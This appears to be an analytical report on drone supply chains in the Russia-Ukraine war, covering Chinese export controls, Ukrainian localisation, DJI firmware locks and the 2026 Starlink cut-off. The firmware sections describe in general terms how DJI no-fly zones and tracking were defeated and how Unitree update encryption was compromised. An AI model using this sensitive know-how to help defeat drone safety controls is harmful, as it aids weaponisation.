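The growing number of manufacturers is weak evidence against severe harm. OSW counts 41 new companies in the arms industry in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and another 107 in the first four months of 2025. Drones account for almost all of the industry's growth since the invasion. Entrepreneurs would have been unlikely to join at this rate if they had expected to find no parts. However, more companies competing for the same motors can raise prices and lengthen queues even without Chinese limits.

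By early 2026, lack of money probably limited Ukraine's drone output more than lack of parts did, so higher prices probably did more harm than late shipments.

Several forecasts of a collapse have not come true so far. Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine's last drone supply route after flooding Russia* (October 2025) relayed a German report that Beijing had closed the routes through Poland and the Baltic states. The article put China's share of Ukraine's drone components at about 60% and predicted that Ukraine's long-range strikes would soon run into trouble. An FDD article that month warned that new Chinese controls might halt the drone industry. Ukraine made more drones in 2026 than in 2025, so either the routes did not close completely or manufacturers found others.

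### What Ukraine can and cannot replace

Ukraine responded to the restrictions by replacing imported parts with parts made at home. This localisation has gone furthest with frames, which more than 85% of the 30 companies in Snake Island's poll make themselves or buy from Ukrainian firms. Half buy Ukrainian communication systems, about a quarter buy Ukrainian motors, and only two buy Ukrainian flight controllers.

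Ukrainian companies have succeeded in designing their own thermal cameras. At least four make them, and two of the most common models cost about the same as a comparable Chinese camera, or less in large orders. The companies can also change the cameras quickly at pilots' request, for example to let them adjust the contrast in flight so that targets are easier to see. But two of the companies still use Chinese lenses and sensors, and by some estimates about 90% of the thermal cameras sold in Ukraine are Chinese. China also controls over 80% of world production of germanium, which thermal sensors and lenses need.

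In 2023 Ukraine had no maker of small drone motors. The start-up Motor-G spent a year and a half developing them, began mass production in December 2024 and was approaching 100,000 motors a month by autumn 2025. That would be enough for 25,000 drones a month, about 6% of a monthly target of 400,000 FPV drones. Motor-G imports its magnets, copper wire, and winding and testing machines, largely from China, so a licence requirement for magnets can stop a Ukrainian motor factory as well as a Chinese one.

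Price is another obstacle. DroneXL (2026) lists a Chinese motor at around $70 and a Ukrainian one from Motor-G at about $150, more than twice as much. Both prices are too high for a single small FPV motor, so they may be for a larger type or a set of four. According to DroneXL, Ukraine can build a complete drone from domestic components when it needs to but will not do so at scale in the near future. DroneXL describes this ability as supply chain insurance.

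Ukrainian workshops assemble other parts from imported components. They solder flight controllers on Chinese circuit boards and wind imported optical fibre onto spools. Only one Ukrainian company makes the converters that turn the drone's video signal into light. Battery makers have more choice, because they can use Korean or Taiwanese cells. Packs made with these cells cost $90 to $130, about the same as foreign packs.

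Magnets are the hardest part to replace. In 2024, Vyriy Drone tried to build an FPV drone entirely from local parts. It managed this for most components but still had to use Chinese magnets and some Chinese electronics. Ukraine has rare earth deposits, but they are in areas that Russian troops occupy and would be very expensive to mine.

Ukraine's tax law also made localisation harder. The 2023 VAT exemption covered finished components but not the materials and smaller parts used to make them. A drone maker could import a Chinese motor free of VAT, while a Ukrainian motor factory paid VAT on its magnets. This gave Chinese suppliers an advantage over Ukrainian manufacturers until at least the autumn of 2025.

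By 2026 Ukraine depended less on Chinese drone parts. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, told RBC-Ukraine that manufacturers had already replaced imports, though the same article reports that the country still buys batteries, carbon and some other materials abroad. In *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*, Fulco (2026) also reports that dependence has fallen drastically since 2022, but that some essential Chinese parts are difficult to replace at the necessary scale and cost.

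### The EU's waiver for Chinese parts

The European Union has also had to make an exception for Chinese parts. It is lending Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, partly to buy weapons, and wants the money to support Ukrainian and European industry. Components from third countries may normally make up no more than 35% of the equipment's value, according to Agence Europe. The law allows exceptions, including for equipment not made in Ukraine or Europe.

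The European Commission's press release of 1 April, *Commission takes preparatory steps on financial support for Ukraine* (2026), reports that the Commission approved exceptions for the first group of purchases, drones, and describes the exception as limited to urgent operational needs. On 30 June the Commission paid out €3.9 billion, the first part of a drone tranche of around €6 billion. Euromaidan Press' *Brussels let Ukraine spend EU defense funds on Chinese drone components*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the exception lets Ukraine buy certain Chinese parts that the EU does not make in sufficient quantity.

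The waiver is better evidence of dependence than the manufacturers' complaints, because EU governments had argued at length about limiting the role of foreign suppliers and had little reason to pay Chinese companies if European ones could deliver. It also suggests that Ukraine could still get Chinese parts in the summer of 2026, since permission to buy them would otherwise have been useless. It does not show what Ukraine paid for the parts or how long it waited for them.

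### Parts for Russia

Russia has bought Chinese drone parts throughout this period. Snake Island reports that Chinese companies sent at least $67 million worth of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone makers in 2023 and 2024. About $14.5 million of this went to companies involved in making Shahed-type drones in the Alabuga zone. The shipments came from 97 suppliers and included aircraft engines, chips, camera lenses and carbon fibre.

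These figures alone do not show that China favoured Russia. Ukraine's recorded drone-part imports in 2024 alone, mostly from China, were twice the Russian total, though that total covers only sanctioned companies and is therefore a minimum. The trend in trade is stronger evidence. Tollast found that China was tightening exports to Ukraine while the flow of drone components to Russia grew, as did cooperation on assembling drones there. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that China supplies nearly 90% of the critical technology Russia obtains despite Western sanctions, up from 80% a year earlier.

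Russian buyers also had more money. Oleksandr Yakovenko, the founder of the Ukrainian company TAF Drones, was negotiating to buy the whole output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month, but Russians bought the factory before he could close the deal. At another manufacturer, Babenko could suddenly order motors almost without waiting, because the main Russian customer had bought the production lines to move them to Russia. Both stories date from before 2025 and come from Ukrainian businessmen, but they describe an advantage that Russia would have had even without export controls.

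A licence system can add to this advantage if officials process one side's orders faster or overlook false declarations, even without a written policy of favouring Russia. Beijing says it adopted the control to keep civilian drones out of war. The control caused documented delays for Ukraine, while Russia paid a premium for Chinese goods but kept receiving them.

### The first weeks of the November 2026 list

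The revised Chinese list could affect Russia more directly. It took effect on 18 November 2026 and requires licences for drone engines with more than 16 kilowatts of continuous power and for jet engines with at least 400 newtons of thrust. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says the list covers engines for the Geran drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Licensed, not banned*). He thanked China for the rules and said Ukraine had given it details of the components and their manufacturers.

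The motor entry covers only drone propeller motors that run on at least 48 volts, deliver at least 3 kilowatts in total and at least 3 kilowatts per kilogram of weight, and turn no faster than 3,000 times a minute. The small motors of an FPV drone usually run on about half that voltage and spin many times faster, so they appear to fall outside it. The entry does fit the slow, powerful motors that turn large propellers on crop-spraying drones. Ukraine's heavy bomber drones use farm-drone motors, so the entry may hinder Ukraine more than Russia's Geran production.

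The radio entry covers equipment designed for the listed drones if it transmits with an effective power of at least one watt or lets one station control more than ten aircraft. FPV drones are not on the list because their batteries run out too soon. But the entry for autopilots specially designed for drones has no performance threshold, and customs officers could interpret it to include ordinary flight controllers.

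Several Chinese parts that Russia uses remain outside the rules, according to BlackSeaNews's *Китай обмежив експорт компонентів для дронів* (2026). They include the boards in the Geran-2's jam-resistant antennas, navigation modules, stabilised cameras and the small motors that move the Geran-4's control surfaces. Vlasiuk called China's list of restricted parts a beginning and said it covered only some of the components important to Russian weapons.

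There is no evidence yet that fewer parts are reaching Russia. China has required licences for certain drone engines since September 2023, but exporters were still shipping engines for Russian drones labelled as "cooling units" in 2025. Enforcement will therefore matter more than the wording of the rules. The ministry also published the list a month before it took effect, which gave Russian factories time to stock up.

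Customs figures for the last weeks of 2026 may show a drop in engine exports, but they would miss mislabelled shipments. Evidence from wreckage will take longer to appear. One chip in a Geran-4 that came down in August 2026 had been made about six months earlier. If engines take as long to reach the battlefield, wrecks with engines made after the rules took effect will not appear until about May 2027. Until then, finding a Chinese engine in a Geran will not show whether the rules are working.

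## Firmware locks: what defeating and repairing them has shown

Unlike export licences, which apply before a drone leaves China, firmware locks still limit what the owner can do after the sale. Hobbyists, paid specialists and eventually two armies have worked to remove the locks on DJI's drones.

### How a lock works and why owners can defeat it

To enforce a no-fly zone, a drone needs a satellite receiver, a stored list of forbidden areas, and code that compares its position with the list. DJI's flight controller makes this check before it allows take-off. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that drones inside a restricted zone used to be unable to take off. A drone that reached the edge of a zone slowed down and hovered, and one that got in landed by itself while the pilot could steer it only sideways.

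Makers protect such code by encrypting the firmware, so that outsiders can't read it, and by signing it. To sign an update, the maker calculates a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a private key, a secret number that stays inside the company. Each drone holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. If someone changes even one character of the file, the signature no longer matches and the drone rejects the update.

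A signature proves who made a firmware file, but not that the file is free of flaws or up to date, so an old version with a known flaw still carries a genuine signature. The maker can program drones to reject older versions, but that check is also firmware and may have flaws of its own. The owner has physical access to the drone, can refuse updates, and can spend months looking for a single flaw, which everyone with the same model can then use. The maker has to find every flaw and then get the fix onto drones whose owners don't want it.

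A hardware specialist at the security firm IOActive, quoted in ASIS International's *Flight Path Compromised*, called DJI's drones "not an easy target" because the company encrypts and signs their firmware. But Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, confirmed that some of the encryption keys circulating among hobbyists were genuine. These keys let outsiders read parts of the code and search them for flaws, but not sign their own version.

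Every DJI drone also needed a function that could open a restricted zone, because police, firefighters and commercial pilots with permission to fly near an airport could apply to have one opened.

### DJI's no-fly zones, 2013 to 2025

DJI first closed off the areas around airports to its drones in 2013. It added more zones in 2015 and 2016, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). One covered Washington, after a DJI Phantom crashed on the White House grounds.

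DJI first used the zones against an armed group in late February 2017, when it closed large parts of Iraq and Syria to its drones, according to Vice News' *ISIS will no longer be able to use DJI drones as weapons*. The Islamic State's drone bombing campaign peaked after the zones appeared. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, puts the number of drone bombings at between 60 and more than 100 a month in the spring of 2017, and quotes a fighter near Raqqa who still expected about 15 a day in June. By September, reported drone sightings had fallen to seven a month.

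The no-fly zones are unlikely to explain the fall in Islamic State's drone activity, which came half a year later. In *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead*, Hennigan reports that US officials credited airstrikes in eastern Syria. They had an interest in saying so, but the group was also losing its territory. Rassler cites a report that the group got around a no-fly zone over Mosul, but cautions that it was unclear how well the workaround performed. The zones may have kept some drones on the ground, but nobody counted how many.

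DJI expected little from its no-fly zones. Its spokesman Adam Lisberg said in Vice's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?* that people using its drones for harm were attacking a system "not designed to be undefeatable". Pilots could skip the updates that contained the zones. Lisberg also believed that the zones had cost DJI sales, because some customers chose drones without them.

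In May 2017 DJI tried to make updating and registration harder to avoid. It announced that after a coming firmware update, any drone not activated online would lose its live video and fly no higher than 30 metres and no further than 50 metres from the pilot (quoted in Murison 2017, *DJI, Hackers, Conspiracy Theories and the Geofencing Controversy*). These restrictions would make a drone nearly useless to a soldier. But the announcement tied them to the new firmware, so owners who disliked them had a reason not to update.

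Within weeks, a Russian company was charging $200 to lift the 500-metre height cap on a Mavic and up to $550 for a circuit board that also removed a Phantom's speed limits and no-fly zones, according to IBTimes UK. The company's website showed a picture of a drone about 1,700 metres above Moscow, more than three times the permitted height.

DJI responded by removing vulnerable firmware versions from its servers and updating the drones that had them. It also warned that its warranty would not cover damage caused by modifications. In *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo* (Murison, 2017), one modifier said the fix was already weeks old and had changed nothing, because older versions were widely available and users went back to them. This was a boast from someone with a reputation to defend, but the trade in modifications evidently continued after the patch.

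DJI later removed most of the hard blocks itself. On 13 January 2025, DJI (2025) turned its restricted zones in the United States into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app shows an alert and the pilot decides whether to fly. It had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier. DJI said it did this because aviation authorities hold the pilot responsible and American rules now require most drones to broadcast an identification signal. The US Federal Aviation Administration told Hunterbrook that it does not require manufacturers to impose no-fly zones. Hunterbrook has a sister investment fund that may trade on its reporting.

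In a second statement, DJI said the zones had always been a tool for education, not enforcement. This is hard to reconcile with drones that would not take off, as Murison had already complained in 2017. The change probably made no difference to the fighting in Ukraine, because it applied to other countries and both armies were already removing the limits. It does show that a company can remove a lock it adopted voluntarily whenever it chooses.

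### A no-fly zone over Ukraine, and a signal that exposed pilots

Three weeks after the invasion, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, asked DJI to block drones that people had bought and activated in Russia, Syria and Lebanon. DroneDJ's *What DJI said in response to Ukraine's request to block Russians* (2022) reprints the reply. DJI said it could not identify users or see where they were. It said it would close the whole country to DJI drones, "no matter who is flying them", if Ukraine formally asked. It added that this would not be foolproof, since the new zone would take effect on a drone only after its owner had gone online to update it.

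The offer, which Fortune (2022) also reported, shows a basic weakness of firmware locks in war. Both armies flew the same models in the same areas, so a lock based on location would have grounded both. Ukraine relied on camera drones more than Russia did in March 2022, so the lock would have hurt it more. DJI instead stopped selling to both countries that April.

A different piece of DJI's firmware did harm soldiers. DJI's drones regularly broadcast their own position and the pilot's, and the company sold a receiver called AeroScope that airports and police used to read the signal. Ukrainian crews said Russian troops were using AeroScopes to find them. PetaPixel's *AeroScope Discontinued* (2023) relays Ukrainian soldier Volodymyr Demchenko's account that a round landed about 30 metres away within 30 seconds of his drone's landing. In C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from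 Russian surveillance* (2022), a spokesman for a Ukrainian drone unit said Russia could begin to target the unit's crews within five or six minutes.

DJI had told Fedorov that nobody could turn the signal off. Researchers had quietly shown in 2018 that this was wrong, and in early May 2022 programmers released free software that turned it off. An officer of Ukraine's 68th Brigade said new drones on which the software did not work began to appear in June. DJI had apparently blocked the software within weeks, and crews who received the new drones had to find another way to modify them or fly with the signal on.

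This is the best evidence that a firmware lock has hindered an army for a time, though how long is uncertain. In *Aeroscope use by the Russian military*, a hobby-forum user called Cymru claimed that everyone preferred the Mavic 2 and earlier models because users could not yet silence the newer Mavic 3. One anonymous hobbyist's claim is weak evidence, but the first Russian firmware of the kind described below, released in July 2023, was for the Mavic 3. Other tools existed before then, so the June 2022 repair could probably have held up Russian units for no more than a year.

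DJI discontinued AeroScope in March 2023. By then, Schiller and colleagues had shown that the signal could be read without an AeroScope. In a study for a security conference that winter, they took DJI's firmware apart, worked out how the signal was built and wrote a decoder that ran on ordinary radio equipment. The signal was not encrypted, though DJI had earlier allowed the public to believe it was, and anyone in range could read the locations of the drone, its starting point and the pilot.

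The team also found 16 flaws in four of the five DJI devices it tested. Some let a person with access to the drone take full control of its software, which is the first step towards switching off a lock. DJI fixed all 16 after the researchers reported them. The study therefore describes the drones as they were in 2022, and the fixes protected only the owners who installed them.

### The "1001" firmware

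Russia's best-known answer to DJI's locks is "1001", a modified version of DJI's firmware made by a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, it disables the tracking signal, removes no-fly zones and limits on height and distance, and lets the drone fly without satellite positioning, so that false satellite signals can't mislead it. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that the firmware allows larger batteries. By July 2025 the group had reached version 53 and had extended the firmware to other DJI models, including a Mavic with a camera made for surveying crops.

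The group does not publish the firmware. Soldiers or volunteers take a drone to a service centre, where staff install the firmware from a laptop that the group supplies and updates from a central server. Shakirov, a Russian cybersecurity analyst, thinks the group does this to keep the firmware from civilians and Ukraine. There are occasional reports that a version has leaked.

According to DroneXL, the developers claimed in August 2024 that they had converted more than 90,000 drones since July 2023, or about 7,500 a month, at more than 400 service points. They claimed 100,000 by the middle of that month, 200,000 by 2 March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. Shakirov calculates a pace of about 500 drones a day over that winter and 560 a day in the spring.

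Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian drones, doubts the numbers and says nobody outside the group can check them. Shakirov finds them plausible, because 500 a day is only one or two for each centre. They are also in proportion to Ukraine's purchases, since Russia would convert about 180,000 drones a year at that rate and Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light camera drones in 2024. But the group depends on public support and benefits from a high total. It may also count installations rather than drones, so a Mavic that came back for a newer version would be counted twice.

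Even a much lower number would mean that conversion has become routine. CTC Sentinel (2025) reports that Mavics are modified "on an industrial scale" in the war to hide their identity and location. DJI's locks have not kept the drones out of combat, but they have added a step between buying a drone and using it at the front.

### An attack on the firmware's own supply

In July 2025 intruders broke into the server that supplied the service centres, put false messages on the laptops' screens and shut the server down. The developers told the centres to disconnect their laptops until further notice. They first said the intruders were extremely unlikely to have tampered with the firmware, and after a check they said that the copies installed in the previous week were unchanged. Nobody else could confirm this, and the group had a strong incentive to reassure its users.

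The locks on the drones had failed, but the firmware that removed them came from one server, which gave Russia's opponents a single point to attack. The developers had created this weakness by keeping the firmware secret. If they had published it, there would have been no server worth attacking, but Ukraine could have studied the code and used it on its own drones.

Shakirov estimates that the pause could have held up 500 to 560 drones a day. A week without the server would have delayed 3,500 to 3,900 drones, about 1.5% of the total that the group claimed. This is an upper estimate, because it relies on the group's own figures and other modified firmware was available. The army could still have received those drones later. If each of 400 centres converted one extra drone a day afterwards, they would clear the backlog in about ten days. Drones that already had the firmware could keep flying.

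The length of the outage is unclear. The only published indication seems to be a later article by The Record, which said the attack had "briefly" disabled the systems, and that suggests days rather than months. No report appears to show that a Russian unit flew fewer missions or ran short of Mavics. Shakirov warned against overrating the attack and thought it would matter only if the pause lasted long enough.

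An earlier attack better illustrates how claims about such operations grow. In February 2024, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* announced a successful attack on another Russian program for modifying DJI drones. According to Kyiv Post, Russian troops lost access to their drones and probably could not steer them with their normal controllers. Shakirov describes a smaller effect, in which users could not update their controllers through the project's servers. Shakirov's version is more credible because a drone and its controller communicate directly by radio, so a server failure would not normally stop a flight. Neither account gives the date the service returned.

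### Unitree's update keys

Unitree's robots have had more basic problems. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (September 2025) reported a flaw that let an attacker take over a robot by radio and use it to infect others nearby. Unitree had written the same encryption keys into its robots' firmware, and one of the researchers had published them in July 2025.

A second finding, from February 2026, is that outsiders can alter Unitree's updates and the robot will accept them as genuine. Unitree encrypts its updates, but outsiders can obtain the material needed to decrypt them. The National Vulnerability Database (2026), a US government register of security flaws, lists the flaw based on a report by a hacker group in Austin, Texas. The entry covers the Go2 and, apparently, every other product Unitree was selling at the time. According to the entry, there was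 no publicly known way to exploit the flaw without the owner's knowledge.

That last limit matters to an owner who fears sabotage, but it doesn't help Unitree against an owner who wants to change the robot. Until Unitree redesigns its update system, a buyer with modest technical skill could probably remove a firmware lock meant to enforce the company's pledge not to arm its robots, such as one that stops a robot inside a military training area.

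There is no evidence that the Chinese army or any other has used the flaw. The Chinese army may not have needed to, because the armed Unitree robots shown on Chinese state television carry bolted-on weapons, and attaching a mounting bracket doesn't require modified firmware.

### What a lock costs an army

Locks do not seem to have reduced the number of drones at the front. Russia nearly caught up with Ukraine in camera drones while DJI's limits were in force. The only recorded interruptions came from attacks on Russian servers, which hit the tools for removing the locks.

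How much a modification adds to a drone's price depends on who does it. In 2017, hobbyists paid $200 for the modification, which added about a fifth to the price of a Mavic Pro, then around $1,000. A copy of finished firmware costs almost nothing, so an army that converts thousands of drones pays mainly for the technician's time and the trip to the service centre. The trip adds little cost if the centres are on the route volunteers already use to deliver drones.

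Firmware locks cause two delays. Whenever the manufacturer releases a new model or repairs a lock, modifiers have to find a new way around it, which may have taken anywhere from weeks to a year for the Mavic 3. This delay affects the whole army at once. Each drone then has to wait its turn to be modified at a centre. Soldiers can still fly unmodified drones during both delays.

The locks have done the most damage to the drones' performance. A pilot who flew with the tracking signal on risked artillery fire, and one who kept the height cap had to fly lower than the camera allowed. Modified drones may now perform better than DJI intended. Serhiy Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, told 112.ua that new firmware helps Mavics climb out of jamming so operators can recover them, and that some of the drones last for months. It is unclear which firmware he meant or how many drones he had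 seen.

Switching to other drones limits all four effects. Ukrainian firms now make their own camera drones with firmware that has no zones, according to Army Recognition's *Ukraine's indigenous recon drones challenge China's DJI Mavic 3 across the battlefield*. The article still rates the Mavic higher for picture quality and ease of use. FPV drones, which make up most of both countries' output, come from workshops that choose their own flight software, so no manufacturer can lock them.

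Nobody seems to have published what a conversion at a Russian centre costs, how long it takes, how often it fails, or what share of Russian Mavics fly unconverted. Ukrainian forces could estimate that share from their radio logs, because conversion stops a DJI drone from broadcasting its position. If the logs from July 2025 showed more Russian Mavics broadcasting in the days after the attack, the increase would indicate how many crews had flown without waiting for the laptops to work again.

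## A sudden cut-off: Starlink access for Russian drones in February 2026

In early February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, cut off the Russian army, which had been using its Starlink internet service without permission. A provider can end an online service for any customer at any time because the service runs on the provider's own equipment, whereas a firmware lock sits inside the drone, where the owner can spend months trying to break it.

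### How household internet became a drone part

A drone's ordinary radio link has a short range and is easy to jam. A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna that connects to satellites overhead, so the pilot can sit anywhere with an internet connection. Its narrow beam points at the sky, which makes it hard to jam from the ground. DroneXL, summarising an investigation by Simon Shuster in *The Atlantic*, reports that Russian crews fitted the small Starlink Mini to several types of attack drone and steered them from inside Russia at ranges approaching 500 kilometres.

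Older satellite services are much less useful for piloting drones because their satellites orbit so high. Russia's Yamal satellites, which belong to a Gazprom company, are about 36,000 kilometres up, so the drone's picture takes about a quarter of a second to reach the pilot, and the pilot's command takes as long to return. In that half-second, a drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers about 12 metres, enough to miss a lorry. Starlink's satellites orbit at roughly 500 kilometres, so the delay is far shorter.

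SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. According to The Insider's *No connection*, Russian buyers imported terminals through other countries and activated them in the names of front men there. Russian government databases listed some of these terminals as meeting technical regulations. Reports of Russian troops using them date from 2024. At first the terminals mostly connected units near the front to the internet and relayed video from scout drones. Some units mounted them on horses to make mobile access points.

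From late 2025, Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit, regularly published videos of Starlink-guided strikes 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that tracks the fighting daily, attributes the increase in such strikes in January 2026 chiefly to Starlink terminals (*Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, 2026).

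### Two steps in a week

On 27 January a Russian drone, reportedly steered over Starlink, hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Another had recently flown past the windows of the government building in Kyiv. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just become defence minister, took evidence of Russian Starlink use to Musk.

SpaceX began with a speed limit, in force by 31 January, that disconnected terminals moving too fast. Sources put the limit at 75 to 90 kilometres an hour. This stopped fast winged drones but did not affect dishes on the ground or most slower machines. Russian engineers then tried to adapt their drones to the limit.

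The second measure was a list of approved terminals, which Fedorov announced on 2 February. Ukrainian soldiers registered theirs through the army's Delta software, and civilians through public service centres or the state's online portal. SpaceX disconnected the rest. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* and DroneXL both date this to 5 February. Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX's Starlink block is already disrupting Russia's elite drone unit as predicted* gives ISW's date of 1 February, but also reports that Russian complaints began on the 5th. The later date is more likely, since Fedorov had not yet announced the list on 1 February.

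SpaceX needed Ukraine's help to cut off Russian users because both armies used the same terminals in the same areas. About 200,000 terminals were in Ukraine, and only half had arrived through official channels, so disconnecting every irregular account would also have cut off many Ukrainian units. Serhiy Beskrestnov, the defence ministry's adviser on the matter, said that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time and that the switch caused them no serious problems.

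### What the counts show

The cut-off resembles an experiment, since SpaceX disconnected nearly all Russian users at about the same time, but the period in which little else changed lasted only from 5 to 7 February. Ukrainian forces attacked in the Zaporizhzhia region on 8 and 9 February, and on 10 February Russia's internet censor began to slow down Telegram, a messaging app that Russian soldiers relied on.

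The most quoted figures are the Ukrainian General Staff's daily counts of combat engagements, which fell from 338 on 1 February to no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. The Insider puts the average for January and February at about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusual and the week after it was fairly ordinary. The count also fell three days before SpaceX disconnected the unregistered terminals. The speed limit was already in force by then, but a limit on fast drones could hardly have halved the number of infantry attacks overnight.

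Monthly figures point the same way. *126 km² in February, 245 in January, some 630 last November* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front, counted only 4% fewer Russian assaults in February than in January. Because February is about 10% shorter, assaults per day rose by about 6%, although DeepState noted that fewer soldiers took part in each. Russian territorial gains halved in February, but they had also halved in January, when Russian units still had Starlink.

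One Ukrainian commander told *The Independent* that the cut-off had reduced the effect of Russian drone attacks near the front by 20% to 40%. Welsch repeats the estimate in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* without explaining how the commander arrived at it. The range is plausible, but it is one commander's impression rather than a measurement.

The evidence is stronger for the drones that had needed Starlink most. After 4 February, Rubikon kept posting videos of strikes but no longer named the places. The Insider found no Rubikon video of a strike deep behind Ukrainian lines after the start of the month. Ukrainian soldiers noticed that the Molniya, a cheap winged drone that had been hitting supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region, had disappeared. ISW still saw disruption from the cut-off across the front three weeks later, according to Kyiv Post's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment,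 February 26, 2026* (2026).

By Welsch's count, Russia launched an average of 181 long-range drones a night in February, 27% more than in January. Most of these drones can follow a stored route without Starlink. So Russia was not short of drones in general when its Starlink-guided strikes largely stopped. More of the long-range drones failed to get through, but Welsch attributes that to Ukraine's new interceptor drones.

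### What soldiers and officials said

Russian military bloggers described chaos. Alexander Sladkov, a pro-war television correspondent, wrote that control had returned to its 2022 level, and another blogger reported that most command posts had lost their video feeds. A mobilised soldier gave a milder account, comparing the situation to the first half of 2023. A Ukrainian soldier in the east told The Insider that Russian scout drones were flying much less.

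Russian officials denied all this. Deputy Defence Minister Alexei Krivoruchko said the loss of the terminals had not affected the drone forces. Another general said only a few units had used them, mainly to mislead the enemy. The bloggers are more believable, because they support the war and gained little by admitting that the army depended on an American company. Some may have exaggerated, since volunteers were raising money for replacement equipment and had long-standing quarrels with the ministry.

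Ukraine and SpaceX had an interest in presenting the cut-off as a success. Fedorov had asked for it, and Musk announced on X that it seemed to have worked. DroneXL's claim that Russian front-line communications suffered a "complete collapse" goes beyond the evidence, since OSW reports that Russian forces fell back on traditional means.

### Other explanations

Bad weather grounds small drones and could explain a few quiet days, but nobody seems to have published a comparison that accounts for it. It is unlikely to explain the longer change, because fog and snow would have hampered Ukrainian drones too, and bad weather doesn't usually keep one type of drone away for weeks while long-range launches increase.

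The Telegram restrictions came too late to cause the first complaints. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) also notes that the authorities agreed to postpone slowing Telegram in the war zone. Units without Starlink had trouble reaching Telegram anyway, so some complaints about the app may really be about the satellite link.

It is harder to tell how much the cut-off contributed to Ukraine's counterattack. ISW called the attacks "localized and opportunistic" and thought they probably took advantage of both the Starlink and Telegram blocks (Kyiv Post, *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 11, 2026*, 2026). Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, which might have brought gains without any cut-off. In the same week, Russian troops advanced near Sloviansk, Lyman and Kostiantynivka, although they had lost Starlink there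 too.

Estimates of the land that Ukraine regained vary widely. The best-known figure, 201 square kilometres in less than a week, is based on ISW's maps. BSS reports that analysts thought Russia had controlled only 72 of those square kilometres and had only claimed the other 129. A more cautious estimate, for part of the front, is 49 square kilometres. General Oleksandr Syrskyi's figure of more than 400 square kilometres covers a whole month. None of these figures shows how much land Ukraine would have retaken if Russian units had kept their terminals.

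### Cables, dishes and bought registrations

Russian units replaced part of the service within days. By 9 February, Beskrestnov reported mass deliveries of terminals for the Yamal and Express satellites. Drone crews made more use of mesh networks, in which each drone or relay passes the signal on to the next. Other units laid fibre-optic cable or went back to field telephones. Units also turned to other civilian products, going back to Chinese radios and setting up chains of Wi-Fi bridges, including some from the American company Ubiquiti.

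The Yamal dishes were a poor replacement. Soldiers complained on a pro-war channel that wind or snow shifted the dish and broke the connection, that 50 gigabytes cost 6,000 roubles, and that the link could barely send a message. Users needed an internet connection to find the settings for the dish. The dishes are also large, and a Ukrainian expert told The Insider that they often gave away the position of a company or battalion command post. Almost every trench had been online before February, but afterwards only the higher levels of command were.

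Russia also tried to get back onto Starlink by paying Ukrainians to register terminals. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Police arrested a couple in the Odesa region who had agreed to register a terminal, and the couple face life imprisonment. Ukraine's prisoner-of-war agency said that Russians were pressuring the families of captured soldiers to register terminals too.

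Ukrainian hackers exploited the demand by setting up fake registration services. They charged Russian soldiers almost $6,000 in total and collected the locations of 2,420 terminals. They also identified 31 Ukrainians willing to register terminals for Russia. If both sides' claims are roughly right, the hackers located about twelve Russian terminals for every one that got back online.

### From March to December

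Forecasts made in February differed because they were about different things. One Ukrainian commander expected partial replacements within one or two months but nothing as efficient as Starlink for three to five years. Another told the BBC that Russia would need about six months to find an alternative, and The Insider reported Ukrainian estimates that rebuilding the chains of command would take up to six months. The six months after the cut-off ended in early August.

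Russia's main hope was Rassvet, a planned network of low-orbit satellites like Starlink's. In February it had six test satellites in orbit and was behind schedule. 24 Канал's *Россия уже использует аналог Starlink для военных операций в Украине* (2026) reports that Russia launched 32 more in two batches, in March and July. The network was still a tiny fraction of the size of Starlink's. A low satellite crosses the sky within minutes, so a network this small leaves gaps when none is overhead.

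The first reports of Rassvet steering drones over the front came in October, eight months after the cut-off. *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites analysts who called the network small, slow to launch and partly broken. In November, Ukrainian military intelligence told Reuters that Russia was using Rassvet for military communications (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*).

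Physical evidence followed in December. Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations* describes satellite equipment that Ukrainian specialists found inside a Molniya, a drone type that had vanished from the Dnipropetrovsk region in February. It is unclear how many drones carry this equipment. *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports another launch and Beskrestnov's warning that Ukraine has six months to build jammers against the network.

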